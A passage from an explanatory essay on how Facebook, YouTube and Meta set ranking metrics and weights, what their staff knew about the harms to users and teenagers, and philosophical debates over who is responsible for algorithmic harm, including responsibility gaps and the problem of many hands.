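(The two accounts disagree about replies to event invitations. Metz gives 15 points for an RSVP, and Hagey and Horwitz give 30.)

Facebook then multiplied the points by a number for the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment between strangers was worth 9 points, as much as nine likes at full value. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, whether it was an insult or a condolence.

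The data scientists' evidence for their numbers was only about exchanging feedback. Jenna Burrell, research director at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The experiments also measured how well each kind of feedback got people to post more, which was the company's business problem, and not whether a reader was glad to have seen an argument with 16,000 comments.

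Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said in January 2018 that he expected the change to reduce time spent on Facebook but improve users' wellbeing. He cited research that passively watching video was worse for wellbeing than interacting with people. Internal training videos and memos also gave a decline in engagement that had already begun as a reason for the change. Improving wellbeing and reversing that decline were compatible aims, at least at first, because, as an employee said in one of the videos, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

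Facebook told Metz that it had tested three strengths of the new scale on some users before launch. The change worked by the measures the company was watching. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz reported that time spent on the platform fell, although Metz quoted a 2019 note reporting that people spent more time looking at their News Feeds.

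### What staff reported, and to whom

The first warnings came within months, in the summer of 2018, when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

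A publisher that depends on Facebook traffic has an interest in complaining about the algorithm, so Facebook checked the complaint itself. A research memo from November 2018 found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. The memo compared the feed to fast food and said that the financial incentives the feed created did "not appear to be aligned with our mission".

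In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported what European political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own estimates, and parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own conduct. But a separate 2019 report, summarised by Nieman Lab (2021), found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns.

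The same month, a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Colleagues later traced part of the problem to a term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Facebook weakened this term for political and health posts in the spring of 2020, after early tests showed that the change reduced false content.

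Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. She wrote in a memo afterwards that he was open to testing it, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had introduced MSI (meaningful social interactions) as a proxy for time well spent with friends, but by April 2020 a proposal to repair the damage the metric caused could not go ahead if it materially lowered MSI.

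In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. That is a good answer to anyone who blames Facebook for polarisation as a whole, but it doesn't address the narrower finding by Facebook's own staff that the formula rewarded publishers and parties for being angrier.

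### The angry face

The best-documented weight is the one for the "angry" reaction, which *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces through the internal documents.

| Date | "Angry" | "Love" and "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 likes | 5 likes |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From about September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions more weight than likes because it reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort and so shows a stronger response. It also tended to give new features high weights so that people would use them. One employee warned that the change could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. In public, the company said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Zuckerberg encouraged people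 to use the angry face to show that they disliked something, although doing so would lead Facebook to show them more of it.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* fairly objected that the newspaper's headline implied Facebook had singled out anger, when all five new reactions had the same weight. Anger was also a small part of the total. In 2020 people clicked it 429 million times a week, against 63 billion likes, so even at five points each, angry reactions would have added about 2 billion points to the 63 billion from likes. Techdirt also wrote that the 2018 cut applied only to anger, but Merrill and Oremus say it covered every reaction, and an internal note from December 2019 supports them.

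In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. By July of that year, staff were circulating a proposal to give several reactions no more weight than a like. A later version would have kept "love" and "sad" at four times the weight of a like. This required senior managers to be "comfortable with the principle of different values for different reaction types", and the company dropped the plan to apply it worldwide at the last minute. Some staff had reasonable doubts, since anger can also fuel a protest movement against a corrupt government, but giving every emotion the same weight was also a choice, and its results were known.

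Further research in 2020 found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. The communications department had a say in the new weight in the ranking formula. According to the document that settled it, quoted by Metz, the team chose between 0 and 0.5 "after discussing with Comms" to see which was "more externally defendable".

After Facebook cut the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. The company had hesitated for more than a year over a trade-off that its own measurements later failed to find.

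The company told Merrill and Oremus in October 2021 that the weight was still zero. Meta has not published Facebook's current weights, but it now uses survey answers in ranking Reels. In August 2026, it agreed to a $17 billion settlement with 47 states. The settlement includes a hard cap on children's daily use, no push notifications during weekday school hours and limits on features such as like counts (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). These measures restrict how long and how often children use the apps more than they restrict what the ranking formula rewards.

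### YouTube changes its metric twice

YouTube's managers also replaced a flawed metric, as Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, explained in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). In 2011 YouTube treated every click as a sign of satisfaction, even when the video disappointed the viewer. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on a promising thumbnail, find a person in a bedroom talking about the match, and go through several more such videos before finding any tennis.

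In 2012 YouTube added watch time as a metric, and views immediately fell by 20%. The company says it accepted the loss because it believed viewers would get more value. A change of metric often looks like a failure on the old metric, because the system no longer optimises for it. A team whose target was views could hardly have launched this change alone, so someone with authority over the target had to agree. The loss was probably less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because longer viewing leaves more room for advertisements.

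Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people can spend time on videos they don't value. Goodrow gave the example of staying up late watching random videos. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". The company uses a model to predict these ratings, and checks it against some real ratings that were kept out of its training.

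Valued watch time is an improvement, but it still favors longer videos. Suppose a system ranked videos by predicted valued watch time alone, and viewers watched every video to the end. A 40-minute video with a 50% chance of a high rating would score 20 minutes. A 15-minute video that every viewer would rate highly would score 15 minutes and rank lower.

YouTube's managers also decided that viewer satisfaction should not always determine what the system recommends. Goodrow wrote that a viewer may be delighted with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but that the company doesn't want to recommend it. People trained with published guidelines rate videos for accuracy and potential harm, a model learns from their ratings, and the system demotes videos it classifies as borderline. YouTube reported that US watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels people didn't subscribe to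 fell by 70% after it began doing this in 2019.

According to its current help page, YouTube's recommendation system aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". Its signals include survey answers, watch history, likes and "not interested" feedback. PPC Land reports that a YouTube director told an interviewer the weighting varies between people and devices, so time spent may matter more on a television and a like more on a phone. In a presentation covered by Social Media Today, YouTube said that it maximises long-term satisfaction "so viewers keep coming back", which makes satisfaction hard to distinguish from retention. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan still listed expected watch time as YouTube's main objective. Outsiders can't tell how far the surveys have displaced watch time without knowing the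 weights.

### What Meta knew about teenagers

The New Mexico judgment contains documents from inside Meta on how its products affect teenagers. An internal report from 2018 described autoplay, endless scroll, low-value notifications and count updates as "addictive-like". A May 2020 presentation called "Teen Fundamentals" drew on nearly 80 of Meta's own product studies. It explained that the part of the brain responsible for judgement and foresight is still developing in adolescence, and that teenagers' appetite for novelty and reward makes them "very vulnerable". It also described approval and acceptance as "huge rewards for teens" and said that notifications, comments and likes keep teenagers coming back. One of its graphics showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions and then to less time spent.

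By June 2023, another presentation acknowledged that "teens have worse integrity experiences than adults", meaning more trouble with harmful content and contact. The same presentation called teen ranking "especially driven by engagement terms".

Narayanan testified that Meta could have set other goals, such as optimising for education, relying less on impulsive signals, and measuring value over the long run. The algorithm improves at whatever metric it optimises, he said, and "right now it's getting better at showing engaging content". The judge agreed that maximising engagement was not the only way to design such a system.

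At trial, Meta mostly argued that many other things affect teenagers' mental health. After the judgment, it told Fortune (2026) that it works hard to keep people safe and has been transparent about the difficulties. It said it would appeal and keep defending itself against "claims that misrepresent the facts". The judge accepted that other conditions in the state harm young people, and found that Meta had significantly improved its protections for adolescents during the lawsuit.

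These replies concern how much harm Meta caused, but they don't refute Narayanan's point about who sets the goals. The documents also have limits. "Addictive-like" is a researcher's label for design features, most of them outside the ranking formula, and a slide about engagement terms doesn't give their weights. The existence of a report doesn't show which managers read it. Taken together, though, the documents make it hard to believe that the company as a whole did not know.

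### A result that no one chose

Decisions that each look harmless can together produce a harmful feed. Suppose a company's teams launch thirty changes in a year, each of which raises use by 0.2% in a two-week test and lowers users' wellbeing by 0.003 standard deviations. If the effects add up, use rises by about 6% and wellbeing falls by 0.09 standard deviations, as much as people in one experiment gained by leaving Facebook for four weeks.

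No team could have detected this in its own test, because an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.003 requires about 1.7 million survey responses in each group. But a company that kept one group of users on the old design all year could detect the combined effect with about 1,900 responses per group. Whoever decides whether to run year-long comparisons could therefore have found the effect with a fairly small survey, even though the individual engineers could not have known about it.

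Team targets make the problem worse. Some teams promote posts and others demote them by changing the same score. In 2019, a Facebook data scientist discovered that this score had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but some reached a billion. The usual penalty for a harmful post halved its score, so bringing those posts back to average would have taken more than twenty halvings. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. The posts stayed at the top after the ranking teams had applied their boosts and the integrity team had applied its penalties.

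Old weights are also easier to keep than to change. Facebook chose its 2018 values in about a month, under a deadline, but staff who wanted to change them had to show that no important metric would fall. Facebook had also given live video a weight of up to 600 to encourage people to broadcast, and internal documents linked this to the rapid spread of several low-quality videos. The company cut the maximum to 60 only after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

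This account fits the launch of MSI better than what came after. In January 2018, probably nobody at Facebook wanted Polish politics to become nastier, and few could have predicted it. By April 2020, the chief executive had received the warnings and a proposed remedy that had already worked for political and health posts. Stepanov's memo records his decision to keep the formula for everything else.

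### What one engineer can do

An engineer who thinks a ranking is doing harm can raise it internally, refuse the work, leave, or disclose it.

Raising a concern is the easiest of these options, and at Facebook it sometimes worked. Staff got the company to weaken downstream MSI for two kinds of content and eventually to cut the angry reaction's weight to zero. It helped that the angry reaction was simple to fix. An employee argued that changing a few numbers would be easier, and raise fewer policy concerns, than building a system to recognise toxic comments. A written warning can also serve as evidence of what the company knew. The 2018 report on addictive-like features was before a judge eight years later.

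An employee who refuses to change a weight in the algorithm probably achieves little alone, because a colleague can make the same edit. A refusal matters more if the work requires rare skills, if a launch needs that employee's approval, or if a whole team refuses together.

Leaving has a similar weakness, because the company keeps the formula and loses a critic. Arturo Béjar ran Facebook's Protect and Care team until 2015, then returned as a consultant on wellbeing at Instagram from 2019 to 2021. At the federal trial in August 2026, he testified that Meta's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*).

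Disclosure by employees has had the largest effect on what outsiders know. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave internal documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Her lawyers provided redacted versions to Congress, and a group of 17 news organisations obtained them. The public learned much of what it knows about the points, the memos and the rejected proposals from those documents. An employee who discloses documents risks their career, may be sued, and has little control over how others present the material, as the argument over the angry-face headline showed. Disclosure also tends to come late. When the public learned that an angry face had been worth five likes, Facebook had been counting it as zero for about a year.

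## Whether the system can be responsible, and whether anyone else is

A model's predictions determine what a particular user sees, and nobody at the company chooses the items or looks at the predictions. Philosophers have debated whether the machine is to blame when it causes harm, or whether nobody is, mostly in discussions of elevators, landmines and driverless cars.

### What it takes to be responsible

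On most accounts of moral responsibility, a person is responsible only if they meet three conditions. They must have had control, which means they acted freely and had some alternative. They must have known what they were doing and what was likely to follow, or at least have been able to find out. And they must be able to respond to reasons, which means recognising a reason to act differently and sometimes acting on it.

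A driver who crashes during an unexpected seizure lacks control of the car. A nurse who gives an injection from a bottle mislabelled at the factory lacks knowledge, and a two-year-old who bites another child can't yet respond to reasons as an adult can. All three have an excuse. But people can also be responsible for their own lack of control or knowledge. If a doctor had told the driver to stay off the road because of seizures, we would trace responsibility for the crash to the decision to drive.

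A ranker like X's does badly on all three conditions. Its output largely determines what appears on the screen, but it cannot choose a different objective or decline to rank. It has good estimates of what a user will do, and perhaps some trace of her insecurities, but no estimate of how the videos will affect her. As for reasons, suppose a girl's doctor writes to the company that its dieting videos are making her ill. An employee who reads the letter has a reason to act, but the letter does not affect the ranker until someone turns it into a weight, a filter or training data.

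Language models are a harder case. If the doctor's letter went into the prompt of a model that reorders the feed, the model might well move the videos down and produce a sensible explanation. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) argue that today's autonomous systems are still not responsible agents, because responsibility requires at least moral awareness, reflection, understanding, motivation, deliberation and judgement. They observe that language models often make up explanations for their own mistakes, but they also cite evidence that people do the same, so making up an explanation can't be enough to rule out responsibility. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* gives a better reason for doubt, which is that blaming someone makes sense only if they can understand the complaint and respond to it appropriately. It is unclear whether any language model can do that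 in the relevant sense. X's ranker clearly can't, because it takes in no complaints.

### Accountable, but not responsible

The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed a way to judge machines morally without deciding whether they have minds. They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. Whether a thing has these properties depends on how much detail the observer includes. They call an agent good if all its actions stay within some moral threshold, and bad to the extent that its actions exceed that threshold.

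Suppose the threshold is five dieting videos a night for anyone under 16. A recommender that shows twenty videos in one night to a girl under 16 has crossed it, and Floridi and Sanders would call the recommender accountable as the source of the harm. They would not call it responsible, because praise and blame require intentions. Because the recommender is accountable, people can correct it by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it.

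In *Computer systems* (2006), Deborah Johnson argues that computers matter morally but are not moral agents. She starts from a standard account of action with five conditions: an agent has beliefs, desires and an intention to act; the agent does something outwardly; the inner state causes the outward act; the act has an effect; and the effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed. A recommender arguably meets the last four, since its scores cause a video to appear on a girl's screen. It fails the first because it has no intentions. Johnson illustrates the role of intention with two men who have identical beliefs and desires about a woman they both want to stop. One shoots her and the other doesn't, because only the first formed the intention to act.

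Johnson also rejects the idea that a computer is morally neutral, like a falling rock. Suppose a child steps on a landmine years after a war. Nobody meant to kill that child, but somebody designed the mine to explode under pressure and somebody else buried it. The explosion results from the designer, the mine and the user together. Johnson argues that the same is true of a program that searches for vulnerable computers and learns better ways to break into them, because "it learns as it was programmed to learn".

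The operator of a feed corresponds to the soldier who lays a mine, because it deploys the recommender for its own purposes. The girl holding the phone is usually called the "user", and she does supply input, but her position is closer to that of the child in the minefield.

Johnson concludes that computers "can never be" autonomous moral agents, but her argument doesn't quite support this. When others point out that some computers, like people, are unpredictable, she replies that we can't know whether their kind of freedom resembles ours. That justifies suspending judgement about future machines. But there is little reason to ask whether a system that multiplies predicted clicks by weights has freedom like ours.

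In practice, both views lead people to fix the recommender, but people who call it accountable may stop there. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) object even to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms", because it directs attention to the technology and away from those who develop, own and operate it. Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author, had earlier compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting.

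### Matthias's responsibility gap

If the machine can't be responsible, the obvious candidates are the people behind it. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that for machines that learn, those people may not be responsible either. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge and control.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody does. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer answers for defects. If a candle burns down the house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the candle maker is.
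3. A learning machine has no such manual. Its behaviour depends on what it meets after leaving the factory, and nobody can read off from its internal numbers what it has learned.
4. Machines that must adapt to changing conditions have to learn while in use, by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.
5. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it works too fast or has information that they lack.
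6. So for some of the machine's actions, nobody had enough knowledge and control, and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.
7. Society can't do without these machines, so it has to face the gap.

Matthias's best-known example is an elevator system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented that particular delay.

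The argument seems to fit recommenders well. X's ranker learns from logged behaviour, works in a fraction of a second and has parameters that nobody can interpret directly. No engineer could have predicted that it would show a particular girl a particular video on a given day.

But the engineers didn't need to predict that. Suppose 10 million teenagers use an app, and its ranking draws one in 10,000 of them into watching dieting videos every night. The expected number of such teenagers is 1,000, and the chance that there are none is about *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. A company that has measured the rate can be certain that such teenagers exist, even though it can't name them in advance.

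Matthias anticipates this reply and rejects it. He writes that knowing 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance does not rule out errors, and so does not help assign responsibility. That may be right for the owner of one building. But a manufacturer that sells a thousand elevators should expect about thirty to fall outside that range, and it can decide in advance whether thirty is acceptable and what to do for the people inside them. We already judge drug makers and airlines by what they did about such risks, without asking them to predict who will be hurt.

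The last premise is also weak in the case of a feed. Matthias is thinking of machines that explore planets, control traffic, and diagnose cancer where no specialist is available. An app can fall back on a chronological feed or limit one kind of video. People also make some important choices that the system doesn't learn. A ranker learns which videos a teenager will watch to the end, but people decided that watching to the end was worth two points.

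### Replies to the gap

Several philosophers think Matthias treated different problems as one. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four. The examples in the right-hand column apply the paper's definitions to recommenders.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom it would be fair to blame | Every employee involved has a good excuse |
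| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to others | An engineer can't tell a parent why the feed showed a video |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A public broadcaster can't explain a feed it bought from a contractor |
| Active responsibility | People who see their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to carry it out | A manager thinks teenagers' sleep is another team's job |

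Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that learning machines worsen the culpability gap Matthias described but did not create it, since large bureaucracies and corporations had long caused harms for which no one was culpable. The gaps need different remedies. Better explanations of a model's output might help the engineer talk to the parent, but they would not make the manager care about sleep.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also criticise philosophers who see little wrong with the culpability gap. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, for example, point out that bridges sometimes collapse even when everyone took proper precautions, and that society tolerates this if the builders made the risk as low as they feasibly could. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what proper precautions for a bridge are, but people disagree about what counts as reasonable care with AI. This reply is strong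 for recommenders, because there is no accepted standard for how long to test a ranking or how many teenagers to survey.

Daniel Tigard denies that there is any responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarizes his argument. Either we can trace the harm to some person, in which case that person is responsible, or we can't, in which case there is no suitable target and the demand for one is a mistake. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he adds that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can extend to new technology. We already have ways of dealing with dogs that bite, and we can likewise insist that a machine do better in future.

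The second half of the dilemma offers the girl's parents very little. They may accept that nobody is a suitable target for blame and still think that someone owes them an answer, or should have made sure that someone could give one. It also matters how hard we look before concluding that the harm can't be traced to anybody, because otherwise the companies with the worst records would seem the least responsible.

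Vallor and Vierkant agree with Tigard that gaps in knowledge and control aren't unique to AI, because people also act from biases they can't see and for reasons they misreport. We hold one another responsible anyway, and Vallor and Vierkant favour the view that this is justified because it teaches people to act better. But it can teach someone only if they have something at stake, such as guilt, a reputation or a friendship. They call the absence of such stakes a "vulnerability gap". A ranker has nothing at stake, and large organisations can shield their staff so well that they have almost nothing at stake either. An engineer at a social media company, for example, may never meet or hear from anyone the ranking has hurt.

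A more direct reply to Matthias is that deploying a machine you can't predict is itself a choice. Johnson calls it "risky behavior" and says designers should be careful about what they release. We applied the same reasoning to the driver with seizures. Even Matthias concedes in a footnote that an elevator maker might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers.

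Defenders of the gap answer that refusing every unpredictable machine would mean giving up many that are useful and safer than what they replace. That is true, but a company has more options than releasing a system or scrapping it. It can test for longer, release to adults first, limit recommendations from the riskiest categories, or watch for problems and be ready to switch the system off. Whether the company is to blame for deploying the system depends on how large the risk was, what the company could have learned about it beforehand, and how much a safer version would have cost. It seems acceptable to release an unpredictable film recommender to adults, but not to 13-year-olds without a plan for finding out what it does to them.

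### Many hands

The harder problem in a large company is that too many people each had a little knowledge and a little control. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what that person had caused and intended, and to examine their excuses one at a time, rather than blame whoever is at the top or the whole organisation equally.

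In 1996 Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software and listed it among four barriers to accountability. The others were treating errors as inevitable "bugs", blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. Cooper and colleagues find all four in machine learning. The people involved include those at other companies, who often supply much of the code and sometimes the model itself. And since every statistical model makes mistakes, a team can describe almost any harm as part of the expected error rate. Suppose tests suggest that a program for detecting skin cancer will be right 94% of the time. Its developers can dismiss each misdiagnosis as part of the expected 6%, and if accuracy later falls well below 94%, they can call that a bug.

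Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm through this process as a solvable technical challenge. A company that runs a recommender can solve part of it by keeping ordinary records of who set each weight, what evidence they had and who approved it.

Responsibility also doesn't shrink just because more people share it. If a launch needs five signatures and five managers sign, each of them could have stopped it, and it would be odd to assign each a fifth of the blame. If it needs only three signatures and all five sign, each manager is still responsible, even though withholding their own signature would have changed nothing. Otherwise, nobody would be responsible for any decision that passed with more votes than it needed.

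When it is unclear who is responsible for a failure, people often blame whoever was closest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses "moral crumple zone" to describe a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system over which they had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation.

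Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the core, and newspapers reported that human error was mostly to blame. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full. A pipe had been clogging for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to fix it. Elish sees the same risk for the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

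No person operates a feed when it picks a video, so blame can fall on whoever is nearest, such as the moderator who failed to remove the video, the parent who never found the right setting or the teenager who kept watching. Safety features can make this worse. Once an app offers a "take a break" button, it becomes easier to blame the child for not pressing it, even if the company knows that hardly anyone does.

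### The company as an agent

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be a responsible agent in its own right. They hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and has the control to choose between them. Calling a company responsible would be only a figure of speech if its judgements were just the sum of its members', but List and Pettit show that they can't always be. Suppose three executives are deciding whether to cap dieting videos for teenagers. All agree that the company should adopt a cap if and only if the videos do harm and a cap would prevent much of it.

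| | Do the videos harm some teenagers? | Would a cap prevent much of the harm? | Adopt the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executive B | Yes | No | No |
| Executive C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each executive's are consistent. If the executives vote only on the cap, the company rejects it, although a majority holds each of the two beliefs that together justify it. If they instead vote on the two factual questions and follow the result, the company adopts a cap that two of the three executives oppose. Either way, the company's position depends on how it combines their views, and it can be at fault for combining them badly.

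A company can answer questions, pay for damage and change its procedures, which covers much of what people want from those at fault. But it can't feel guilty, and a fine may fall on shareholders who knew nothing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote an old complaint against blaming companies, that such bodies have "no soul to blame and no body to kick". A more serious worry is that executives will use the company to avoid blame, but blaming a company for its decision doesn't rule out blaming the people who made it.

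According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, List has since suggested that some AI systems may be enough like group agents to bear a form of responsibility themselves. The doctor's letter shows why this doesn't work for a recommender. A company can receive the letter, discuss it and change the feed, because it consists partly of people who can read the letter and care about what it describes.

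### Four things to ask for

Responsibility can mean blame, or a duty to explain, repair or prevent harm. Blaming someone means judging that they did wrong, and it requires that they had control, knowledge and the capacity to respond to reasons. The duty to explain falls on those who know what happened or can find out. The duty to repair means putting things right or paying compensation, and the duty to prevent concerns future harm.

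Even in small matters, someone can be responsible for responding to a harm without being to blame for it. If a tree that an expert recently declared healthy falls on the neighbour's greenhouse, the owner isn't to blame, but should still say when the expert checked it, probably ought to help pay for the glass, and should have the other trees looked at.

*Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* makes a related distinction between everyday praise and blame and the organised systems of rules by which groups reward or punish conduct. Such a system can assign duties to people who did nothing wrong, and Cooper and colleagues note that these people may be chosen because they can pay, can give an explanation or hold a senior position. Coeckelbergh's (2019) *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* bases the case for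 explainable AI on what people owe to those whom a system affects. A parent may therefore need a different explanation of the ranking from the one that satisfies an engineer.

### Dieting videos every night

Suppose a 14-year-old girl watches a workout video after a classmate makes a remark about her weight. The app ranks videos by expected watch time, and she watches the next few dieting videos to the end. In the first week, two of the fifty videos she sees each night are about losing weight. By the fifth week, twenty are, and she has started skipping meals. Real feeds have done similar things. *Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) cites a 2023 Amnesty International study in which TikTok quickly led users interested in mental health, especially teenagers, to videos that romanticised eating disorders and self-harm.

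How much blame anyone deserves depends on what they could have known, which differs across three versions of the case. In the *unforeseeable* version, the app is one of the first of its kind, and no research or complaint suggests that a feed could do this. In the *foreseeable* version, doctors have published warnings, but the company has never checked its own feed. In the *known* version, staff have found that insecure teenagers see three times as many dieting videos as others do, and a test has shown that a nightly cap would reduce teenagers' viewing time by 0.5%. Executives have read both results and rejected the cap.

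| | Unforeseeable | Foreseeable | Known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who trained the model | No blame | Little | Some, if she saw the study and kept quiet |
| Manager who chose watch time | No blame | Some, for not asking why teenagers keep watching | More, if he saw the study and kept the target |
| Executives | No blame | A good deal, for never paying for the research | The most of any individuals |
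| Company | No blame | Blame for failing to look | Blame for carrying on |

**The model** deserves no blame in any version. It is the thing to change, and its logs are the best evidence of what happened.

The engineer trained the model to predict watch time, and it does so accurately. She may not have known which age groups would use it. If the harm was known, her duty depends on what she saw and whom she could tell. If she had read the study, she should have raised it, even though a colleague might have trained the same model anyway.

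**The manager** had more control, because he chose what the model would predict. Watch time is a reasonable first guess at what people enjoy, but anyone who picks it for an app with many 14-year-old users ought to consider the other obvious reasons they might keep watching, including worry.

**The executives** in the known version meet all three conditions about as clearly as anyone in a large company does. The study shows only a correlation, as they might point out, and girls who are already ill may seek out the videos. That would be a fair objection to a drastic remedy, but the cap would reduce viewing time by only half a per cent, so they don't need proof to justify it. If they think there is a 30% chance that the feed is making 1,000 girls ill, the expected number of cases is 300.

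**The company** can be at fault even if every employee has a decent excuse. In the version where the harm was foreseeable, perhaps the safety team assumed that the research team was studying dieting videos, and the research team was waiting to be asked. Each assumption was reasonable, but the company had arranged its work so that nobody studied the videos.

**The video makers** are not all equally responsible. Someone who films low-calorie recipes for adults can't know that a girl is watching her twentieth such video of the night, and the harm comes largely from watching all twenty. A creator who tells viewers to live on 500 calories a day is to blame for that advice however it reaches them. Creators fall in between if they can see from their audience figures that most of their viewers are young girls but carry on as before.

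**The parents** also have a duty to prevent harm, and some control, since they can take the phone out of the bedroom at night. But they don't see their daughter's feed, and the app would show them a different one on their own phones. They may notice only that she is quieter at dinner. They share the blame if they notice that she has stopped eating and do nothing. If they only failed to guess what the app was showing her, they risk becoming Elish's crumple zone, blamed for something they had little control over.

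**The girl** supplied the signals by watching videos to the end and perhaps searching for more, but that doesn't make her to blame. She didn't know that each video she finished would bring others, and an eating disorder weakens a person's ability to respond to reasons about food. We also don't expect a 14-year-old to resist a system that a company has tuned on millions of people.

### How far "we didn't know" goes

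A company partly controls whether a harm is known or only foreseeable, because it could cancel its research and then truthfully say that it has no evidence of harm. If such ignorance were an excuse, a company's safest policy would be never to study its users. The sensible rule is to judge people by what they would have learned from a reasonable effort. The more users and money they have, the more effort it is reasonable to expect. A platform with 10 million teenagers can run a year-long comparison that a student building a video app for friends could not.

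The company's duties vary less across the three versions than its blame does. In all three, it owes the family an explanation, because only it has the records. It must also act to prevent further harm as soon as it has good reason to suspect a problem. The unforeseeable version can't last long, because after the first credible letter from a doctor, the next girl's illness is foreseeable.

Repair is the most disputed duty when nobody could have foreseen the harm. The argument against making the company pay is that it took reasonable care, and any useful activity causes some accidents. Matthias observes that society usually spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. The argument for making it pay is that it sold advertisements on every one of those videos and could spread the cost of the girl's treatment over millions of users, which her parents can't do. The second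 argument seems stronger, since somebody has to bear the cost and the family is least able to. The company could pay without admitting that anyone there had done wrong.

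## How courts and regulators assign responsibility

If the parents of the girl with the dieting videos sued in the United States, the company's lawyers would probably begin with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 law bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. When a user posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook. Congress passed the law after a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards.

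Section 230 doesn't mention recommendations. A feed consists of other people's posts in an order that the company's software arranges, so a lawsuit over a feed could concern either the posts or the company's own conduct, and American courts have ruled both ways.

### Whose act is a recommendation?

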